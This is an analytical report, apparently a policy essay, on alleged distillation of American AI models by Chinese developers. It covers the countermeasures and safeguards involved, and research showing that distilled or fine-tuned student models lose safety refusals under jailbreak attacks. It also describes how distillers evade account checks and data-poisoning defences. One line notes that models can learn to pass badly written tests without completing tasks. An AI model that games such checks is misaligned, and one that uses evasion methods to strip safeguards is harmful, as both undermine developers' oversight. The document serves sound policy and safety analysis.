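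These papers are public, so their use of American models is not in dispute. But publishing such work is very different from running thousands of fraudulent accounts. The experiments were also small, and they do not show what went into Moonshot's or DeepSeek's leading models. The documents show that the practice is common in China and that the government encourages it as part of a push to spread AI through manufacturing, but they contain no instruction to distill American models.

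### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had claimed that many American companies distill Chinese models.

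The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic and the three agencies agree. Frontier companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and the agencies object to using false accounts to copy a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms. The charge of a double standard answers this objection only if American companies obtained Chinese models' outputs in the same way. They would rarely need to, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights.

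Chinese officials were apparently less dismissive in private. AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation and made no firm commitments, but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific answer in a personal post in July, after the White House accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

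The joke is a good objection to the claim that all of K3 came from Fable 5. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so Moonshot must already have had a strong base model. But 15 days would have been enough to collect some answers and fine-tune on them. The Allen Institute ran the whole post-training of Olmo 3 in about nine days, although that model was much smaller. If Fable 5 contributed to K3 at launch, it probably did so late in post-training, and the advisory includes no measure of how much it helped.

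Other experts quoted in Shen's article called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument is a reasonable objection to the word "theft," which several American officials used, but it has no bearing on how much the student model learned.

### How much a student gains

Early research suggested that a model gains little ability by imitating a stronger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style more than its ability. Human raters often thought the models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's, but they improved little on tests of skills that the training examples did not cover.

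Reasoning models changed this. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after extensive reinforcement learning. The training examples now contained long, worked-out reasoning about problems with checkable answers, and the students' pretraining was much better than in 2023. As with weak supervisors, the student probably had much of the necessary ability already and learned how to use it.

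DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to its reasoning. A company that distills Claude or GPT sees less of the model's reasoning, because American developers hide or summarize it. This is presumably why Moonshot would try to reconstruct that reasoning.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated the effect of the February campaigns in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter for its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives

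16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens.

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a developer could sensibly use ten times as much. So the two companies had enough data to make a real difference to their post-training.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Discounted subscriptions could reduce this, but it would still be far more than the $48 that a transfer from a ready-made helper costs. Distillation saves money for a company that would otherwise spend much more on chips and staff, but it does not make frontier post-training affordable for a hobbyist.

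Anthropic's later figures, which Lambert could not have known when he wrote in February, weaken his conclusion about DeepSeek. Under his assumptions, the 12.1 million exchanges come to 120 to 300 billion tokens within two weeks. If DeepSeek trained on those exchanges, its distillation was no longer a minor experiment.

But Lambert gives two reasons why the number of tokens is a poor measure of the benefit. First, good data from a strong teacher model can make a student model worse, because it interacts with the rest of the training in ways that nobody can yet predict. Working out which answers help, and how to mix them in, is a research problem. Second, the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where the teacher's attempts cannot replace the student's own, so a company that copies answers still needs enough chips to run this stage.

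A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the problems and grading the student's attempts, and Anthropic says that distillers used Claude for both. In February Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek was grading attempts this way during a training run, because its access was spread over so many accounts. Still, good problems and reliable grades are scarce where a program cannot check the answer, such as in legal writing. A strong teacher might help most there, and in OpenAI's experiments, weak supervisors were worst at a similar task, predicting which answers people prefer.

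Lambert concluded that distillation was not crucial to the quality of Chinese post-training, and that its effect on the time gap would be hard to measure. He had expected the issue to fade as reinforcement learning became more important. Instead the alleged campaigns grew, which suggests that the companies find the data valuable. They know more about its effect on their models than any outsider does.

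Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, are much more worried than Lambert and want sanctions, but they too concede that the size of the benefit is unclear and that Chinese companies make advances of their own. They compare the situation to the Cold War "missile gap", when American leaders greatly overestimated Soviet missile production. If Chinese models depend on answers from American models, their scores overstate how well Chinese developers could do without those answers.

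People close to the matter also disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered measurements.

The history of the gap fits poorly with the official's view, though it does not settle the question. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the distance between the best American and the best Chinese model fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP read these values off a chart. According to the agencies, DeepSeek was distilling American models throughout the period when the gap grew, and Moonshot was doing so for part of it. Perhaps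 the gap would have grown more without distillation. SCSP warns that such data cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### A model without a borrowed teacher

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a test of whether a developer can do without another company's model. Microsoft trained a reasoning model without any distillation from third parties. It kept text written by language models out of the pretraining data as far as it could, and it started reinforcement learning from a model that had never been trained on examples of another model's reasoning.

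The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, on a wide range of tests. So a developer can get fairly close to the frontier without copying. Microsoft also argues that distilled ability is faster to acquire but less robust and harder to steer, which makes it a weak basis for a long course of reinforcement learning. In the report's opening argument, Microsoft presents this as a design principle, not as the result of a comparison with a distilled version of the same model.

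Microsoft had resources that few others have. It pretrained the model on about 8,000 GB200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for each token, and it saw 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about seven times the figure for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning then ran for thousands of steps. Export controls make such chips hard to get for the companies that stand accused of distillation. Lambert regards distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because a company that buys answers is in effect using the seller's chips. MAI-Thinking-1 is consistent with this. It proves that a rich developer doesn't need a borrowed teacher, but a developer with fewer chips may benefit from one a great deal.

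The evidence suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers considerably with particular skills, probably most with agentic coding, and saves them time and computing power. It does not establish that distillation is the main reason they are close to the frontier. Training the same base model with and without answers from American models could settle this, but only the companies themselves could run that experiment.

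In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained this way, some of its improvement over K3 came from a stronger model, not only from Moonshot's additional reinforcement learning.

### Countermeasures

The White House set out its approach in memorandum NSTM-4, sent to federal agencies on April 23, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mainly Chinese groups of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance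 of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

The measures were modest. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the government planned to share information about distillation with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign groups accountable. Lawfare doubted that these measures would frighten any Chinese laboratory, and Anthropic later reported larger campaigns, which supports that doubt.

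The day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a tougher measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorize sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. In June, President Trump signed a further directive for military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

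Wildeford and Bearman want the government to restrict exports to the companies and to use an existing law against the theft of trade secrets. They admit that applying this law to a model's answers would be a new interpretation. The model's developer sells those answers to the public, so it would have to explain what is secret about them. Sanctions also need convincing evidence of who did the copying, and a list like the one in the September advisory would be easy to challenge.

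Most of the defense therefore falls to the companies. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which distillers had exploited most often. Wildeford and Bearman propose that companies also verify customers' identities, as banks do, especially for those who buy in bulk.

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they also burden honest customers. Small firms and users in countries with poor identity documents would find them hardest to pass. Distillers can also buy access from someone who has passed. Anthropic found one reseller that had over 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When one company tightens its controls, distillers can move to another. IBTimes UK reports that the alleged use of GPT-6 Astra followed Anthropic's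 stricter safeguards.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a subtler method, in which a company slightly alters its answers to suspected distillers so that the answers make poor training data. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with a similar aim and wants to avoid making answers worse for legitimate customers.

This is difficult because detection is never perfect and distillers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so about eleven in twelve of the people who get altered answers would have done nothing wrong. They would not know about the changes and might rely on the answers for medical or engineering work. Researchers who test a model's safety would be at particular risk, because they send thousands of similar prompts on a narrow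 subject, the pattern Anthropic looks for.

The method may not work well against distillers. A distiller that trains on mathematics or code can check the final answers and discard the wrong ones. The agencies themselves report that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such defenses. Undetected errors may not do much harm either, since the student models trained by Yuan and colleagues improved a lot even when they learned only from solutions with wrong answers. To spoil the data, a developer would have to damage the reasoning itself, which customers would notice more easily.

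Hiding the reasoning is more effective, and most frontier companies already do it. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. But hiding the reasoning also prevents users and outside researchers from examining how the model reached its answer, and early research on reasoning relied on being able to do this.

The surest way to protect a model from distillation is not to sell access to it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so distillers had few ways to reach it. A company could also offer its best model only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling API access, because so much of the business depends on it. He thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop while that access exists, and that limiting chip sales would do far more.

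### Training that needs no account

All the measures that companies can take against distillation act on requests sent to their servers. Somebody who trains downloaded weights with a small helper never sends one. Feng and colleagues kept the large model, both copies of the helper and the training problems on their own machines. OpenAI or Anthropic would have no prompts to classify or answers to alter. Identity checks would not help either, because anyone can download the weights without opening an account with a frontier company.

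Limits on chips would not prevent this training at the sizes researchers have tried. Feng and colleagues needed only a few dozen A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, even to train their helper. A much larger student would need more chips, but it would still avoid the computation required for pretraining, which is what export controls mainly restrict.

Sanctions on the developer of the weights could discourage future releases, but they could not recall a model that people have already copied. Information sharing between companies would not detect the training either, since there is no attack on any of them to report. The supplier of the strong model has usually permitted the training in advance by publishing the model under a license that allows it.

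Measures against distillation can still affect this route indirectly, through the quality of the models that people can download. Most of the weak-to-strong experiments used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which Alibaba released before the campaigns that the agencies and Anthropic attribute to it. Later Qwen models may have been trained on more output from Claude and GPT-5. If a crackdown made the next generation of open-weight models worse, people using a small helper model would start from a weaker model, though the training would be just as cheap.

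## Who can use these recipes, and what they still need

A group doesn't need permission to train a downloaded model, but besides the model and a small helper, it needs problems whose answers a program can check, hardware that can hold a very large model while it trains, and engineers who can run the training. Premise 3 mentions only the model, which is now the easiest of these to get.

### What a cheap recipe leaves out

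Outsiders no longer have to start from a mediocre model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). When the company announced the model in October, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before.

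Checkable tasks are harder to find. Mathematics problems with known answers are plentiful and free, which is probably one reason most of the experiments used them. But training an agent requires working environments, such as a simulated computer with a broken program to fix and a test that recognizes a real repair. If the test is poorly written, the model learns to pass it without completing the task. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot built its own systems for running environments and checking their quality, according to its Kimi blog.

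A small helper doesn't remove this need, because somebody has to train the helper on the same kind of task. The helper must also succeed occasionally, because if it never finishes a long task, it gets no reward and has nothing to pass on.

Frontier developers and the leading Chinese companies build such tasks themselves, and others can buy training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report repeats but does not confirm a Forbes estimate that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.

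The main hardware problem is memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of Moonshot's model card for the model behind K3.1 Pro, lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 times the size of the largest student that Yuan and colleagues trained. The card also lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the model to customers and has published no minimum. A user's notes on Hugging Face put the weights at about 1.56 terabytes and list eight B300s as enough to run them. The eight A100s that Feng and colleagues used would hold at most 0.64 terabytes.

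Training takes far more memory than running. With the usual method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. For Kimi K3 this comes to

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run a version compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter | About 0.9 TB | 8 H200s |
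| Run the published weights | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s |
| Train every parameter in the usual way | About 45 TB | At least 156 B300s |

The last row is based on an assumed 288 gigabytes per chip and excludes the memory for the text the model is processing. At an assumed price of $6 per chip-hour, 20 servers with eight chips each would cost about $23,000 a day. A company with investors can pay that, but it is far more than $48. A group could also freeze the published weights and train a small set of added ones. This method, called low-rank adaptation, might need only a server or two. The experiments with weak helpers do not show whether it would work as well on a model of this size.

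Finally, these recipes need skilled people to make them work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are difficult to engineer. Frontier developers can pay for the best researchers, and much of what those researchers learn is never published. AI agents may be reducing the need for such skill. The nine copies of Claude that improved a weak-to-strong method for $18,000 did work that would otherwise have needed skilled people.

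### Four kinds of user

A university group with one good server can replicate most of the published experiments on small models, including the transfer that took 32 GPU-hours. It can also run a model close to the frontier, because QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed Kimi K3, fits on a single server with eight H200s. The group could study that model's behavior and perhaps train some added weights, but it cannot retrain the whole model, and building hundreds of environments for agents would cost more than most research grants provide. University research on these recipes will probably stay with small models and mathematics for now.

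A startup can rent the chips. According to Bot Mutiny, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. This shows that an outsider can turn another company's weights into a commercial product, but not that the training was cheap or that the result is close to the frontier. Anysphere has an advantage that most startups lack, because programmers use its product all day and it can see which tasks matter to them. A new company would have to buy or build its training tasks, and would probably do best by choosing one narrow field.

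A large company outside the frontier can afford all of the inputs. Microsoft even pretrained its own model, MAI-Thinking-1. Such a company may lack experience with very large training runs, and in China it may also lack chips. Many of these companies have no reason to build the strongest possible model. Airbnb, for example, uses customized Qwen models for customer support, which does not require one.

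State laboratories are more worrying, because they may have the means and the motive to develop dangerous abilities, and outsiders rarely see what they do. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required integrating DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Neither document establishes that the military is training the models further. But a laboratory with the weights on a closed network could do so without the developer's knowledge, and nobody outside could check whether it had kept the safety training.

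A frontier developer has all the inputs, plus base models that nobody else can download, so it can replicate any of the published recipes today. But it may gain little from them. Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried its best weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. A cheap recipe might save money for a company that already pays for full reinforcement learning, but it gives an outsider that could never have afforded such training an ability it didn't have.

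### Where the weights come from

Thousands of developers publish weights, but very few publish strong models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which were better than every earlier open model. It credits DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax with narrowing the gap since late 2024. Their best-known models in late 2026 include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen family has been the usual choice for research on smaller models. American open models include Amazon's Ergo, OpenAI's GPT-oss and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.

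Publishers differ on whether they also release a base version. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3 at each stage of training. DeepSeek released a base version of V3, Moonshot released one of Kimi K2, and Alibaba released them for its smaller Qwen3 models but not for the largest. K3.1 Pro is a finished model, so anyone who downloads it gets the results of Moonshot's post-training. Whether the starting model is base or finished hardly matters for most of the recipes, since Feng and colleagues improved finished models too. It matters more for safety, because finished models have at least some trained refusals, unlike base models.

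The most detailed account of who builds on these weights is a joint report of November 20, 2026, by the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies and concludes that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Bot Mutiny notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

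Airbnb's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models, as IANS observes. A product's name may not show that it is built on a Chinese model either, and the public learned that Composer 2 was only when an independent developer identified its base.

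This part of the investigation matters most for premise 3. If two congressional committees have to ask companies for documents to find out which models those companies run, no government can easily know who is training the models further.

The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on China. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid billions to remove from American networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models could also take years. DoorDash's evidence only weakly supports that warning. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

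One of the chairmen's remedies also conflicts with protecting the safety lead. They want a national effort to develop American open-weight models, so that businesses don't have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. This might well reduce dependence on China, but American open-weight models would be just as easy to download and retrain, and a strong new publisher would make premise 3 more likely to hold.

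### If the publishers stop

Chinese companies may not keep releasing their best models openly. The House Homeland Security Committee describes new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026). Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private while publishing other models, so this was not a complete change of course. Still, a company that believes it can compete with the best American models has more to lose by releasing its weights.

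A general stop to releasing weights would protect the time lead well, although people who already have the weights could keep using them. Suppose all publishers stopped when the best open model was three months behind the frontier. A year later, outsiders would be working with a model 15 months behind. Better post-training could recover only part of the difference, because it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

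If developers stopped publishing their models, the models already published would keep any dangerous abilities they have, and cheap post-training might still bring out more. The effect would be much smaller if only some developers stopped, because outsiders need only one strong publisher. If Alibaba and DeepSeek closed their models while Moonshot continued, the time lead would hardly change. Outsiders would have fewer small helpers to choose from, however, which matters because a helper must use the same tokens as its student.

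Premise 3 is therefore true at present, though only well-funded groups can retrain the largest models. But it depends on the decisions of a few companies, most of them in China, and on the Chinese government's attitude to those decisions.

### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Even if outsiders have the weights and the recipes, they do not necessarily catch up, because the frontier developers are also getting better at training. Pilz and colleagues analyze this with a simple model in which performance p depends on the money i that a developer spends on compute:

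p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

The function fₕ gives the number of operations a given budget buys, and fₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve fₕ, and better algorithms improve fₐ. Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities sooner (the performance effect). The basic version of the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Under these assumptions, the leaders stay ahead indefinitely while each ability spreads, first to smaller companies and eventually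 to individuals.

Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion and a follower $10 million, and that a tenfold increase in either spending or efficiency adds 10 points to a model's score. The leader starts with 90 points and the follower with 70. Efficiency improves tenfold each period, and models become dangerous at 100 points.

| Period | Leader, constant spending | Leader, rising spending | Follower | Follower with cheap post-training |
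|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 135 | 100 | 110 |

If the leader and the follower spend the same amount each period, the gap stays at 20 points, but the follower has a dangerous model in period 3. If the leader roughly triples its spending each period, the gap widens to 35 points, but the follower still has a dangerous model in period 3, because it reaches 100 points then regardless of how far ahead the leader is.

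In the last column, the follower gains 10 points from a cheap recipe that replaces post-training it could not afford before. It now reaches 100 points in period 2. Its gap with the leader that raises its spending is 20 points at the start, 15 in period 1, 20 in period 2 and 25 in period 3. The leader ends up further ahead than it began, but the follower gains the dangerous ability a full period earlier. Defenders lose more than 40% of the time between the leader's first dangerous model and the follower's.

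In the example, the leader gains nothing from the cheap recipe, which is too simple but probably close to the truth. Pilz and colleagues explain that followers catch up when performance has a ceiling, because the leader then has little to gain from greater efficiency. Post-training has such a ceiling, which is the best that a given base model can do. A leader already near that ceiling can only save money, though it could spend the savings on a better base model.

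Pilz and colleagues also relax their assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret, both of which widen the gap. Publishing weights narrows it, because followers get the result of a large investment they did not make.

A model does not have to be the best to do harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

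### Is the frontier speeding up?

In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues considered that AI might become good enough to speed up research, which would let leaders use their better models to extend their advantage. METR has now found signs of this at Anthropic. Its researchers spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, had access to internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

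METR's estimate is quite uncertain. Its central figure is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

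If the estimate is right and the followers had not sped up, the gap should have grown noticeably. For example, a follower that was three months behind in October 2025 would make 12 months of progress at the old pace over the next year, while Anthropic made 24. The gap would then be 15 months of progress at the old pace, which Anthropic now covers in seven and a half months. But the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on general benchmarks. Either the followers have sped up too, or the public comparison understates the lead because companies keep their newest models private. Both are probably true to some extent.

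Followers can share in the acceleration by using AI in their own research, including models such as K3.1 Pro that they run themselves, and by adopting published methods. They cannot use a frontier developer's unreleased models or unpublished findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that some of what it knows would help its competitors, and a cheap published recipe would not give them that knowledge.

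Faster research may therefore preserve the frontier developers' lead in ability, but it does not give anyone more time to prepare. If progress doubles in speed and a follower stays three months behind, the leader's model is twice as far ahead in ability. Software companies still have only three months to fix the flaws that model finds, and they have to deal with twice as much new capability in that time. The leader could slow down to let the defenders catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down. METR was then partway through its assessment, which measured an acceleration at Anthropic.

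## Whether safety training survives distillation

Premise 4 is that safety training does not carry over by itself. Anthropic similarly warned in February 2026 that models built by copying Claude would probably lack its safeguards. The claim covers several kinds of protection, and some survive better than others when one model learns from another's answers.

A refusal is text that a model writes, so a student model can learn to refuse if its training data include refusals. A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's choices, such as accepting a worse result to avoid hurting someone, and it may affect answers on subjects unrelated to safety. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a student cannot acquire them by training on the model's answers.

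In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models and found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly wrote refusals, while Grok 4.1 Fast returned error messages from a separate safety system. A distiller could train a student on the refusals, but the student would learn nothing from the error messages about how to respond to a dangerous request.

### How students lose refusals

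Li and colleagues at Huawei also tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families with five sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreaks, using 4.6 million queries. The models into which DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 were generally less safe than they had been before distillation. In the worst case, an attack that added encouraging text to harmful requests got unsafe responses from the original Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 7.9% of the time and from the distilled version 58.6% of the time.

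But under a stronger version of that attack, on a different set of requests, a distilled Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses less often than Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B (9.0% versus 16.1%). Some of the other student models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, started as base models, so they had no trained refusals to lose.

The scoring also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content, so a model that reasons has two chances to fail. For four reasoning models, counting the reasoning raised the average unsafe rate from 10.8% to 16.3%. That increase is much too small to explain the result for Llama, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The comparison also leaves out R1, so it can't show whether the students lost their teacher's safety or accurately copied a teacher that was not very safe.

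Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger, safety-trained models of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Training gave equal weight to reference answers and the larger models' probabilities. One version of the training data used the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply, and the other used plain text. The team always tested the small models in the chat format, as people would normally use them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

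| Student | Benchmark | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

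Training in the chat format always did more damage than training on plain text. It also weakened the students' internal ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which plain-text training left mostly intact.

Budathoki and colleagues' results do not fit very well with their conclusion that the student's format is the main cause. When only the student used the chat format, success on HarmBench rose by little more than one point for both Llama and Gemma. The large increases appeared when the teacher used it too.

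Distillation may not be the main cause either. When the team fine-tuned Gemma on the same instructions in the chat format without a teacher, success on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with a teacher. For Llama, however, distillation was clearly worse than fine-tuning without a teacher. Thousands of examples in which the model always helps can apparently weaken its refusals, whoever wrote the answers.

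### A cheap medical copy

Jahan and Sun ran an experiment closer to what a commercial distiller would do. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), they sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of its answers. They used only the text of harmless answers, and the process cost about $12.

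Jahan and Sun then gave the models 50 manually written requests for dangerous help, such as with self-harm or forging prescriptions. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them, the teacher to 33 and the untrained Llama to 23. They conclude that the student learns the teacher's medical skill but its alignment collapses.

The student was certainly less safe than the model it started from. But the teacher, which Jahan and Sun describe as safety-aligned, gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of such requests, so the student could learn little safety from it. Some of the student's compliance may even have come from the teacher. The comparison between student and teacher is also imprecise because it uses only 50 requests. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of unsafe answers are roughly 74% to 93% for the student and 52% to 78% for the teacher, so they overlap.

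### Copying the refusals themselves

An obvious remedy is to include the teacher's refusals in the training data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages.

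All three students gave more unsafe answers in the main run. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B. The Llama increase was not statistically significant when the team repeated the training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame how sophisticated o1-mini's answers were. They estimate that about a third carefully discussed a sensitive subject and stopped short of anything harmful, rather than simply refusing. A small student can learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Removing these examples made two of the students safer than they had been before training, though they still got worse at mathematics.

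Other researchers have transferred refusals more successfully. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a model modified to refuse nearly everything, and the student became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that lost its refusals during specialized training. The original model is the teacher for harmful prompts, and a frozen copy of the specialized model is the teacher for ordinary tasks, so that the student keeps its new skill.

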